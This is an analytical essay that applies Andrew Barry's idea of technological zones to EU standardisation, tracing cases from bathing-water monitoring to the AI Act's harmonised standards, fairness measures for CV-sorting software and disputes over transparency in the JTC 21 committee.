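# Andrew Barry's technological zones and international AI standards

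## What is a technological zone?

Andrew Barry is a British social theorist and geographer who studies the relations between science, technology and politics. His book *Political Machines: Governing a Technological Society* (2001) won the Philip Abrams Memorial Prize in 2002. According to the British Sociological Association's *Philip Abrams Memorial Prize Winner 2002*, Barry wanted to use case studies to rethink two classical problems of social theory: the growing weight of technology and expertise in political life, and the relation between a state and its territory. The cases include European environmental law, intellectual property, science museums and a road protest in southern England. By a technological society, Barry means one that "takes technical change to be the model for political intervention". This is an attitude to politics that is especially strong at present, not a stage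 of history.

Barry argues that much of government consists of making technical practices in different places similar enough to compare or connect. He calls the space this work produces a technological zone. Other scholars have since applied the idea elsewhere, including Salter and Faulkner (2011) in *State strategies of governance in biomedical innovation*. It can also be used to examine the technical standards that support the European Union's AI Act.

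### Definition and borders

Barry defines the idea most compactly in *Technological Zones*, his 2006 article in the *European Journal of Social Theory*. Luitse and Blanke (2026) quote the definition, from the article's first page, in *Zones of (un)certainty*, a study of how doctors and researchers label medical data for AI. A technological zone is a space in which "differences between technical practices, procedures and forms have been reduced", or in which people have established common standards. Either can happen without the other, since laboratories or factories may come to work alike through habit, imitation or a dominant supplier without anybody writing a standard, and a published standard may leave practice much as it was. White (2017) points out in *Rethinking the Spaces of Standardisation through the Concept of Site* that spreading a standard differs from making sure that it is the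 same everywhere.

In *Note de lecture*, a long 2003 review of Barry's book, the French sociologist Michel Callon defines a technological zone in terms of movement. Technologies at one point in a zone resemble those at other points, so a device can travel within the zone and still work. This suggests that a rough practical test is to check whether an instrument, a measurement or a certificate still works, or still counts, after it moves from one place to another.

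The same test helps explain why the borders of zones match neither states nor the globe. A technique works in a new place only if somebody has supplied what it needs, such as calibrated instruments, trained staff, spare parts or legal recognition. This is expensive, and a zone extends only as far as the investment does. It may cover part of one country, or run across several and leave gaps in each. Callon concludes that zones have never coincided with national territories or with the whole world, which he thinks cannot be technically unified. In *Political Machines* Barry describes zones as "discontinuous spaces of circulation and regulation". Shifting restrictions, blockages and points of conflict interrupt them, and no continuous line encloses them. White notes that zones can also overlap or sit inside one another, and that they need constant maintenance.

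Technological zones are also path-dependent, meaning early choices constrain later ones. The 2006 article cites the economist Paul David's work on the QWERTY keyboard, which typists and manufacturers keep largely because everyone else already uses it.

### Three forms of zone

Barry divides zones into three broad forms. White's survey of standards does not use this division, but it contains an everyday example of each form.

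A *metrological zone* develops from common forms of measurement, such as the metre. Two French astronomers measured the distance from Dunkirk to Barcelona to calculate the size of the Earth, and the metre became one ten-millionth of the distance from the equator to the North Pole. A length of platinum later served as the standard. Since the 1980s, the metre has been defined by the distance light travels in a fraction of a second. Callon, following Barry, points out that the standard metre used to be an object guarded in a building and is now an experiment that a properly equipped laboratory can repeat. A common measure therefore spreads only where standardised laboratories also spread.

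An *infrastructural zone* depends on common connection standards. The width of a credit card follows an international standard, ISO/IEC 7810, so that a card issued in one country fits a cash machine in another. A *zone of qualification* forms when people assess objects and practices against common criteria. Many firms are certified under ISO 9001, the dominant standard for quality management, and accredited outside auditors check their compliance.

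Connection standards can be largely self-enforcing. White's example is IPv4, the internet protocol, without which a personal computer would be nearly useless. A firm can ignore its own quality manual without any such immediate failure, so zones of qualification need auditors.

### The bathing-water case

In the third chapter of *Political Machines*, Barry follows the construction of one zone over many years. The zone concerns the water Europeans swim in.

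In December 1975, ministers adopted the European Union's *Council Directive 76/160/EEC* (1976), which covered waters where national authorities allowed bathing and where a significant number of people regularly bathed. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 1976/160*, it aimed to reduce pollution and to inform citizens of how polluted their water was. The second aim in particular required readings from a French beach and a German lake to be comparable, so member states had to measure according to common standards.

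By 1991 the annual report described the water at 20,000 beaches, rivers and lakes. Barry calls the maps of these results "perhaps the most public image of Europe as a technological zone", by which he means a zone in which measurement has made places comparable. Swimmers, journalists and tourist boards could now compare a local beach with one a thousand kilometres away, which no single national survey would have allowed.

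As measurement expanded, however, comparison exposed more differences between laboratories' methods, and these became harder to remove. Nobody could have noticed them while each country measured in its own way. To gauge the differences, scientists had to organise interlaboratory trials, in which several laboratories test matched samples so that a spread in the results would point to the laboratories rather than the sea. Specialists call this spread "laboratory effects". Meanwhile, new standards undid some of the earlier alignment.

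Later evidence suggests that this problem persisted. A new directive replaced the old one in stages from 2006, and the European Commission's *Bathing water* now reports 22,000 sites, of which 96% meet the minimum standards and 85% rate as "excellent". These grades add a zone of qualification to the metrological one, since a beach can now fail, meet the minimum or rate as excellent. Yet two weeks after an annual report showed a similarly high share of excellent sites, MacErlean (2022) reported in *Water sampling of bathing waters not fit for purpose* that pollution experts called the sampling rules "laughable". The annual report also covered Albania and Switzerland, which are not in the Union, so the zone extends beyond the Union's border.

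Bear (2016), in *Tracing bacterial legalities*, identifies a problem that trials between laboratories cannot resolve. Under the directive, inspectors measure at fixed places and times, while water, bacteria and animals move. Two laboratories can therefore agree perfectly about a water sample without showing that it represents the beach. Managers also respond selectively, controlling certain animals but tending to ignore sun and wind.

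### Patents and oil

A technological zone depends on more than measurement. Before a technology can circulate, people must agree on what it is and who may use it, and much of that agreement is set out in intellectual property law. A gene or a piece of software may be patentable in one zone and not in another. Callon treats this difference as a barrier to circulation. Strictly, only the property right stops at the border, since unpatented software can still cross.

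With software, lawyers have to decide whether a program is original, which depends on ideas of authorship that differ sharply between French or German law and the law of English-speaking countries. They also have to separate the idea from its material expression to detect copying, and define what the program consists of to tell one version from another. With genes, the questions are whether a gene is natural or artificial, and whether the scientist who isolates it has discovered or invented it. Barry quotes the European Commission's answer that "Genes are not patentable as such, in other words in their natural state". An isolated gene, however, counted as artificial. Callon finds the wording so ambiguous that only further interpretation can give it a meaning. If national courts and patent offices interpret it differently, their decisions divide the zone, even though every member state has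 the same text.

In the 2006 article, Barry turned from Europe to the international oil industry, especially the pipeline that a BP-led company was building from Baku through Georgia to the Turkish coast. Mahony (2022), in *Geographies of science and technology II*, highlights two points from the article. The first is that a zone "accelerates and intensifies" what people and things can do, in particular directions and with unpredictable effects. The second is that the borders of zones help people draw other distinctions, such as those between modern and non-modern or capitalist and non-capitalist.

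Barry's related 2010 chapter, *Transparency as a political device*, shows how such a line can work in practice. It examines the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, which the British prime minister Tony Blair launched in 2002. Governments that join disclose what they receive from oil, gas and mining companies, and the companies disclose what they pay. Supporters expect this to separate the legitimate market from corruption and state crime. In Barry's 2006 vocabulary, the initiative looks like a zone of qualification that assesses whole states, among other things. São Tomé e Príncipe, a small island state off West Africa, had adopted a petroleum law and a national oil account before it earned anything from producing oil. The disclosure rules also have gaps. Published reports combine payments, so readers cannot see what a particular company paid unless the government and the companies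 agree to show it.

### Politics and the political

Barry distinguishes *politics* from *the political*. He uses *politics* to mean the settled handling of disputes, in which familiar parties take familiar positions through existing institutions. *The political* is the opening of new disputes, with new objects, new places and sometimes new groups of people. An issue can therefore involve a lot of politics without opening any new disputes.

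Callon illustrates the difference with two of Barry's British cases. In London's West End, the government set up a scheme to monitor air quality. Infrared sensors recorded carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from passing vehicles, while other equipment logged each vehicle's speed and estimated its age. The scheme was meant to make drivers "exhaust aware" so that they would change their behaviour. The measurements mainly showed that poorer people drove the more polluting cars, and discussion settled into a familiar argument about social justice. Drivers declined the role the scheme offered them. Callon attributes this to fatalism rather than ignorance, since they understood how complex the problem was and how strong the interests behind it were.

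Protesters against a planned bypass at Newbury, west of London, achieved more without sensors. They had different views and interests and did not represent any existing group. They publicly pointed out damage as it happened, with journalists present. Barry treats their actions as "demonstrations" in both senses of the word, a scientist's proof and a protest march. Callon considers the actions political because they went beyond the existing ways of classifying the issue.

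Technical work can provoke disputes as well as close them, and protesters are not the only people who reopen settled matters. Callon cites Yannick Barthe's research on nuclear waste, in which quite traditional politicians reopened a matter that economic and scientific interests had closed. *Material Politics*, Barry's later book on the Baku pipeline (2013), describes the Georgian village of Dgvari, which landslides were slowly destroying. Consultants paid by BP took measurements and reported that the villagers did need to move, but that the pipeline would not make matters worse. The dispute continued, and in July 2004 it brought officials of the International Finance Corporation to the village. Barry found that the unprecedented quantity of published information about the pipeline had multiplied disputes instead of reducing them.

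### Callon's reading and Sarikakis's objection

Callon concludes from the European cases that Europe missed its chance to become a full technological zone. Building a zone requires common intellectual property rules and an active standards policy, and both raise questions about ethics, ownership and nature that go well beyond engineering. He thinks a zone becomes integrated only if people can argue about these questions in public, but Europe's governments and experts kept them to themselves. The bathing-water figures might have started arguments over who caused the pollution or who had access to the clean beaches, but the subject grew steadily more technical and stayed with specialists.

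Callon presents this as Barry's own pessimistic conclusion, but it fits awkwardly with Barry's remark that the maps gave an image of Europe *as* a technological zone. The two can be reconciled if being a zone is a matter of degree. Under the 2006 definition, common measurement of bathing water is enough for a zone of some kind, even if the laboratories are imperfect. Requiring public debate adds a further condition, which looks too strong as a general rule. Bank cards fit cash machines across the world, although hardly anyone has debated their width. The condition is more plausible for gene patents, where the law has not converged because the question of what a gene "as such" is remains unsettled.

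Callon says that he goes beyond Barry in two places. First, he draws a parallel between the laboratory and the news media, arguing that both produce events and try to make them stand up to scrutiny. Second, he proposes a remedy, which is to give the name "procedures" to the rules, conventions and devices that help people bring such issues into public view and organise the argument over them. Anyone who derives a programme for opening standards to the public from *Political Machines* is therefore drawing on Callon as much as on Barry.

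Katharine Sarikakis, then a lecturer in communications and media policy at Coventry University, reviewed the book much less favourably in *Working the Differences*. She accepts that Barry usefully treats technology as part of political life, but thinks his omissions separate it from the society that makes it. She complains that he hardly mentions economic integration, even though Brussels and London are centres of corporate power as well as decision-making, and technology depends on stock markets, research budgets and international capital. She also finds too little about inequalities of gender, race, class and geography, and no account of culture, although the book's admirers praised its treatment of "technical culture".

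A defender of Barry can fairly answer the last charge by pointing out that Barry defines a technological society by its attitudes, which are entirely social. Barry's later writings also help to defend him on corporate power. He spent years studying a pipeline led by BP, and in the transparency chapter he repeats Michael Watts's criticism that economists writing about oil states leave out the transnational companies. This work shows that the concept can accommodate corporations, but not that the 2001 book did so.

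Inequality is harder to analyze with Barry's concept. Class appears in the West End case, but Callon's retelling treats it as the old story into which a new issue collapsed. Sarikakis could reasonably reply that the old story is the important one for people who cannot afford a cleaner car. The definition of a zone also includes no account of who gains when differences shrink. Salter and Faulkner describe the world trade agreement on patents as the scene of continuing conflict between richer and poorer states. Barry's concept can show where patent rules have converged, but finding out whose rules they were and who bore the burden of the convergence takes a separate inquiry.

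## How does EU law try to create a common technical space for AI?

Other scholars used Barry's concept to study EU regulation well before the AI Act existed. Faulkner (2009), in *Regulatory policy as innovation*, followed the making of EU rules on tissue engineering, which develops living substitutes for damaged tissue. Negotiations over the rules helped to form the field that the rules would govern, a counter-example to the common view that regulation lags behind innovation. The definition of the technology was malleable, and the choices made about it affected the range of producers, the structure of the market and the direction of later products. Faulkner therefore prefers to call the field an emergent technological zone rather than an industrial sector, which makes sense if the rules and the industry took shape together.

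*Business oriented EU human cell and tissue product legislation* is more critical of the same body of law. According to the study, industry pressed policymakers for rules that would support a strong single market in tissue products. The resulting requirements were expensive but suited companies, and legislators left out contentious social and ethical issues. This lends some support to Sarikakis's complaint about corporate power, since a zone can emerge from public rule-making and still reflect the wishes of its strongest members.

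Badenoch (2011), in *Harmonized Spaces, Dissonant Objects, Inventing Europe?*, applied the concept to museums and archives. Badenoch describes the EU's digital heritage policy as an attempt to create a smooth space of European culture, and follows the development of a joint online exhibit on the history of technology. Unevenness appeared during that work, and Badenoch recommends treating it as an occasion for dialogue instead of hiding it. This advice suits an exhibition better than a safety law, because visitors may learn from a mismatch between two collections, but a company that wants to sell a product needs to know whether it complies.

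In *European Objects*, Laurent (2022) credits Barry with describing the "technological formation" of Europe, in which technical objects became central to European policy. Laurent's examples include chemicals, food and drinking water. He argues that choosing one descriptive criterion over another has high political stakes, even when the choice looks like a detail.

No published work so far seems to apply Barry's concept to the AI Act. The closest is probably Luitse and Blanke's work on labelling medical data. The comparisons below between the Act's procedures and Barry's three forms of zone are therefore this report's own extension of his vocabulary.

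### From a legal requirement to a presumption

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software for sorting job applicants' CVs as high-risk, along with systems that score exams or decide who can get a loan. Article 17 of the Act requires a company selling such software to run a quality management system, a documented set of procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The Act follows the pattern of EU product safety law, in which legislators state the result they want and leave most of the technical method to standards.

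The Commission starts the process by requesting those standards. It sent its first request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The Act was then still a proposal, so the Commission later replaced the request to match the final law. The new version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management, and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC could have refused the request, but since they accepted it, they must include an annex in each standard that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any relevant requirements it does not cover. If a standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition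 prevails.

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards, including EN 18286, the quality management standard. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that can comment on drafts, including the European Trade Union Confederation and a network of equality bodies. Outsiders still find the process hard to follow, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a call on 27 November for more openness.

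National standards bodies then examine the draft in a public enquiry and vote on it. The draft of EN 18286 went out for enquiry in October 2025, and the formal vote closed on 11 June, according to CEN's *EN 18286* (2026). Once a standard passes, every member body must make it a national standard "without any alteration". The members come from 34 countries, including seven outside the EU, such as Britain, Switzerland and Türkiye. The British body therefore has to adopt the same text as the German one, although British authorities do not enforce the AI Act. This fits Barry's claim that zones need not match territories, but also complicates it, because the common text and its legal effect cover different countries.

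A finished standard does not change anyone's legal position until the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's official gazette. The Commission does this only after checking that the standard meets the request and the Act. In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission explains that manufacturers who rely on a cited standard are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law. CEN and CENELEC had published EN 18286 by 30 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the citation to 14 October, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. For more than two months, companies could follow the standard but were not automatically deemed compliant for doing so.

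The presumption of conformity makes compliance easier to prove. If the CV company follows a cited standard, the authorities start by presuming that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The company may devise its own method instead, but it must then show that the method satisfies the Act.

This presumption may not extend to Article 17. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system, whereas Article 17 sets requirements for the company. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes it more broadly, as covering the "corresponding requirements and obligations". On the narrower reading, a company that follows EN 18286 has good evidence that it meets Article 17 but no formal presumption.

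### What the first standard requires

The October 2025 enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), gives a fair idea of the standard's contents, although the final text differs. A company has to identify the regulations that apply to it and adopt a strategy for complying with them. Its top managers set a quality policy and assign responsibilities. The company also needs procedures for each stage of an AI system's life, including data management, testing, suppliers and later changes. After the system goes on sale, the company monitors it and reports serious incidents. If our CV company retrained its model on new data, it would probably have to follow these procedures before releasing the new version. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system might affect, but it is "informative", meaning that companies need not follow it.

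The drafters also changed the meaning of "quality". In ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, quality includes what customers expect, but in the draft of EN 18286 it means meeting regulatory requirements. If a CV sorter discriminated unlawfully but pleased the employer using it, under ISO 9001 the employer's satisfaction would count towards quality and the breach of law against it, while under the draft only the breach would count.

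This difference helps explain why JTC 21 did not simply adopt an existing standard. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared Article 17 with ISO 9001 and with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Neither standard covers reporting serious incidents or communicating with the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on data management, but companies can choose which ones to apply. Companies can still use work they did for the older standards, because the draft has annexes that match its clauses to theirs.

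CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect when it declares that the standard "changes everything". EN 18286 requires the CV company to have procedures for testing its software, but a quality management standard cannot settle how many suitable applicants the software may wrongly reject. Any common answer would have to come from the standards on risk, data and accuracy, which JTC 21 has not finished.

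### Qualification, measurement and connection

In Barry's terms, EN 18286 belongs to a zone of qualification, because it gives companies common criteria for assessing how they work. Most of the other requested standards set common criteria for assessing AI systems. However, outside auditors are less involved than they are under ISO 9001. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes recruitment, credit and education, but independent assessment bodies currently have a role only for the biometric systems on the list, such as face recognition. The CV company will assess itself, and an authority may check its work later.

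Accuracy is the most likely basis for a metrological zone. In the 2025 request, the European Commission defined accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. It warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one possible metric. The standards must require providers to select and declare their metrics and to measure them reliably. They have to set metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified".

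Two companies could therefore follow the standard and still report figures that an employer could not compare. One CV company might report how often its software agrees with human recruiters, while another reports how many of the people it shortlisted later got the job. Laurent's point about descriptive criteria applies to both metrics, since software can score well on the first by copying recruiters' prejudices, and the second leaves out good applicants whom the software turned away. Laboratories' results diverged even under the bathing-water directive, which did prescribe common measurement. Unless JTC 21 specifies common metrics, its standards will make companies' measurement practices more alike without making their results comparable.

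The AI standards do even less to create an infrastructural zone. A common format for logs would let an inspector read any company's records with the same tools. The request requires the logging standards to cover the Act's rules on record-keeping, but it does not require a common format. The EU does write connection standards elsewhere. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) cited a standard on data exchange protocols for digital product passports, which are electronic records of product information. A passport that used the wrong protocol might be unreadable, but a CV sorter runs just as well if its maker has no quality policy. The AI standards therefore depend heavily on the law for their force, and the relevant parts of the law do not yet apply.

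### Missed deadlines and the 2026 amendment

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays, and the Commission later moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, signing the decision ten weeks before that date. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. The Commission acknowledged that the subject was technically complex and new. Its own timing probably contributed to the delay, because the drafters spent the first year working to support a law whose final text did not yet exist.

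In October 2025 the standards bodies took exceptional steps to finish the standards by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would complete six of the most delayed drafts. A draft with a positive enquiry result could also skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would then deal with the comments only in the next version. A standard could therefore take effect before JTC 21 had answered sound objections to it. The record of a vote in June suggests that EN 18286 did not skip the formal vote.

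The other standards are further behind. JTC 21's draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry only in May 2026. On 21 October the European Parliament briefing listed EN 18286 as the only published harmonised standard, with the rest still in development. Almost three and a half years had passed between the Commission's first request for standards and its citation of a standard in one of the ten areas.

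By then legislators had changed the timetable. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, came into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators attributed the delay to late standards, missing guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities, so JTC 21 was not solely responsible. Still, the delay shows how much the Act relies on standards that companies are free to ignore. The law could have applied without them, but legislators judged that this would cost companies too much.

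The amendment also changed the boundaries of the common space. AI in some products counts as high-risk if it is a "safety component", which now means that the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or that its failure would endanger people or property. The definition excludes functions that serve only convenience or efficiency. Much as in Faulkner's case, the definition of the technology was still changing while people wrote the rules for it. The Commission will now handle machinery separately, by writing AI requirements into the machinery regulation. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards there until machinery has its own, so the two zones will overlap for a time.

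The requirements also depend on when a system first went on sale. If a company lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date, it can keep selling new units of the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. In 2028, an employer may therefore find two CV sorters on the market that do the same job, only one of which has to comply. Legislators also extended a simplified form of quality management from the smallest companies to all small and medium-sized ones. Each exception has a practical justification, but together they make the space less uniform than the phrase "harmonised rules" suggests.

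### General-purpose models

The CV sorter might run on a general-purpose AI model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, which other companies use for different products. The Act has a separate chapter on these models. Their providers could also gain a presumption of conformity by following harmonised standards, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for these models.

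The Commission instead points providers to a Code of Practice, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. Providers may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but doing so gives them no presumption of conformity. The European Parliament and Council cited the code's limited legal effect when, in the 2026 amendment, they removed the Commission's power to approve it through an implementing act.

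The code still needs a good deal of interpretation. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, examines a single commitment about who within a company manages systemic risk. Providers must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The report interprets this requirement using the text's wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and supplies a detailed checklist. The code might count as an early zone of qualification, in which providers share criteria but are still learning what it takes to meet them.

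The Commission may have managed without standards here partly because it alone supervises general-purpose models and can apply one interpretation to every provider. National authorities supervise most high-risk systems, and without common standards they could easily interpret the same article differently. Legislators mentioned this risk when they called for the standards to be ready on time.

Both arrangements affect the CV sorter. Its maker will be able to follow harmonised standards for the finished product, while the developer of the underlying model can follow the code or comply in another way. The maker needs information from that developer to fully document how its software behaves, but no harmonised standard yet sets out what the developer should provide.

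## Do AI standards settle political questions or hide them?

The AI Act requires the maker of software that sorts CVs to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to act against any it finds. The Act does not prescribe a measure of bias, so somebody has to choose one before testing can begin, and that choice may decide whether the software passes.

Barry's distinction between politics and the political, extended here to AI standards, offers a way to examine that choice. A technical standard might close the dispute about what counts as fair, pass it to experts, or open it to people who had no part in it before.

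### One set of numbers, two verdicts

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and software sorts their CVs. Sixty of the men and 30 of the women are suitable, perhaps because fewer women hold a certificate that the job requires. The software shortlists 48 men and 24 women, all of them suitable.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 60 | 30 |
| People on the shortlist | 48 | 24 |
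| Shortlisted share of all applicants | 48% | 24% |
| Shortlisted share of suitable applicants | 80% | 80% |

A measure called demographic parity compares the shares of all male and all female applicants who reach the shortlist. The software fails this test badly, since a woman is half as likely as a man to be shortlisted. Another measure, equal opportunity, compares only the suitable applicants. The software passes it because it shortlists 80% of them in each group.

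The company could achieve demographic parity by shortlisting only 24 men, but it would then shortlist 40% of suitable men and 80% of suitable women, which fails equal opportunity. It could satisfy both measures by keeping the original shortlist and adding 24 unsuitable women. But it would then shortlist 34% of unsuitable women and no unsuitable men, which is unfair by a third common measure. A programmer can calculate these figures in seconds, but they do not show which gap matters most.

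Equal opportunity also depends on who decided which applicants were suitable. Suppose the recruiters who supplied the data had underrated 15 women, and the software rejected all 15. The true number of suitable women would be 45, of whom the software accepted 24, or 53%. The software would then fail a test it had passed. Anyone who prefers this measure therefore has to decide how far to trust recruiters' past judgements, which is a large part of the argument about discrimination in hiring.

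Someone must also decide how big a gap to tolerate and how many applicants a test needs before a gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Where the decision could go

JTC 21's programme includes a standard on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. If the standard prescribed one measure and a maximum gap between groups, it would settle the dispute over how to judge bias for most companies. Buyers could compare products, and a company that passed would have little reason to reopen the question. However, a committee would have decided a question about discrimination that legislators had left open.

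The standard could instead require each company to choose a measure, justify it and record the result. That would move the dispute inside each company, where a few engineers and lawyers might settle it quickly. The Commission's request already tends towards this approach for accuracy.

A standard could also require companies to consult job applicants, trade unions or equality bodies before choosing, and to publish their reasons. This design comes closest of the three to what Barry means by the political, because it would let new people join the dispute. The draft of EN 18286 described such consultation only in an optional annex. Without consultation, fairness could become a subject for specialists, as bathing water did.

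### The fundamental-rights objection

Critics doubt that a standards committee should make such choices at all. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the EU should not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies, particularly the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights. BEUC wants laws to be substantive enough to leave standards bodies little discretion, and wants the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board to check each relevant proposal for hidden delegation. This objection is about authority, and better engineers would not resolve it, because voters cannot remove members of JTC 21 as they can members of the European Parliament.

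The critics also doubt the committee's expertise. In *European standardization in flux* (2026), Hennessy and Mügge ask how much bias should be acceptable in a system after its makers have tried to reduce it, which they consider an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies. They also draw on Almada and De Gregorio's argument that the Act has a "dual soul", part product safety and part protection of rights. Product safety relies on standard tests, such as an electrical test that can be the same for a kettle wherever its owner will use it. Rights often depend on context. Whether a gap in shortlisting is unlawful, for example, may depend on the job and the employer's reasons.

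Hennessy and Mügge cite an older argument that policymakers may like standards bodies because these bodies can resolve sensitive issues away from public questioning. That would be a motive for hiding a dispute, but the argument is not evidence that the AI Act's legislators had this motive.

Court rulings have strengthened the objection. In the 2016 *James Elliott Construction* case, the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In March 2024 it ruled for two non-profits that had asked the Commission for copies of such standards. According to Euronews (2024), the judges found an overriding public interest in disclosure, even though the standards were under copyright. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, concludes that if standards are law, the people who write them should work as openly as lawmakers do.

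### Who takes part in JTC 21?

Corporate Europe Observatory also claims that AI standard-setting is "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". Outsiders can hardly check this claim. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that the committee's internal list shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent, unless the official minutes already reveal them. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which trade unionists coordinate to make the work easier to follow, warns that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

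Researchers face the same difficulty. Hennessy and Mügge compared CEN-CENELEC with ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and with ISO and IEC. They studied more than fifty primary documents and interviewed ten people between October 2024 and March 2025. Most interviewees would talk freely only off the record, and the interviewees were largely people the researchers could reach, so others cannot easily check the findings. Hennessy and Mügge report that JTC 21 has over 1,000 experts, more than any other CEN-CENELEC committee, including many from large technology companies, academia and civil society groups. In November 2025 it had 40 standards published or in development, 31 of them intended to become harmonised standards.

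In March 2025, JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent out a questionnaire about members' nationality, gender and interests. According to the European Commission, the results showed that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against the claim that industry dominates, because the Commission gave no response rate and the results are on a platform that the public cannot open. An "independent" may also be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients. Nor does a headcount show who writes the drafts or who can afford to attend every meeting.

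Money probably matters here. The EU gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, and €366,000 to ETUC, the trade union confederation. These grants cover all kinds of standards, not only those for AI. The Commission's own evaluation found that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

### The case for standards

Defenders can reply that the critics compare standards with open lawmaking, but the more likely alternative is a company choosing its own test in private. Without a standard, the CV company could report whichever fairness measure made its software look best, and an inspector would have no agreed method for checking the claim. The Commission's checklist for reviewing harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests and wording clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices. If a bias standard met those criteria,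 a rejected applicant's lawyer could cite a clause and a number, so a testable duty can give outsiders a new way to start a dispute.

Defenders also argue that public institutions keep control of the value choices, because the Commission reviews each standard before citing it. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the requirements. The Commission also refused to accept the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as sufficient for Article 17, partly because the standard used a different understanding of risk. After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can still formally object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

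These powers work best against a standard that contradicts the Act and are much weaker where the Act leaves a choice open. A duty to look for biases is compatible with both demographic parity and equal opportunity, so an official checking a draft against the law may find no reason in the law's text to prefer either. The Commission accepts that it has no power to interfere with a draft's technical content once the draft meets the legal conditions. In the CV example, that content includes the choice between these two ideas of fairness.

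In practice, officials have more influence than this suggests. Seven were registered as observers in JTC 21 when the Commission replied to the Ombudsman, and they advise on drafts without writing them. Hennessy and Mügge find that the EU has, by its own admission, intervened in exceptional ways, especially when working groups discussed fundamental rights. This suggests that companies do not decide such matters alone, but the officials intervene in meetings that the public cannot follow, and Hennessy and Mügge warn that intervention may damage the legitimacy of European standardisation.

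Besides the figure of 1,000 experts, the defenders point out that Small Business Standards (SBS), which represents small firms, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk and quality management. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. The Commission adds that drafting needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It rejects the conflict-of-interest rules that bind its own expert groups, because they would exclude any company that provides AI systems. That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but publishing employers' names would not exclude anyone, so it does not justify keeping experts' affiliations secret.

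The last argument in defence of the standards is that one that sets out how companies should choose and justify a limit may protect people better than a fixed number. Any single limit would be too strict for some products and too lax for others. A five-point gap may matter little if software only suggests extra candidates for interview, but a great deal if it rejects people automatically. The argument depends on someone outside the company reading the justification, and for a CV sorter the first such reader may be an authority investigating a complaint.

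### The Ombudsman's decision

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, and asked for the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents to be made public. The European Commission (2025) had told Corporate Europe Observatory in January that minutes and participant lists exist, but that only the participating experts can see them.

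The European Commission later defended this. A harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so in the Commission's view the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes. The Commission added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell standards. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied. She pointed out in her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not ruled on documents from the drafting stage.

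The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. She published the request two days later.

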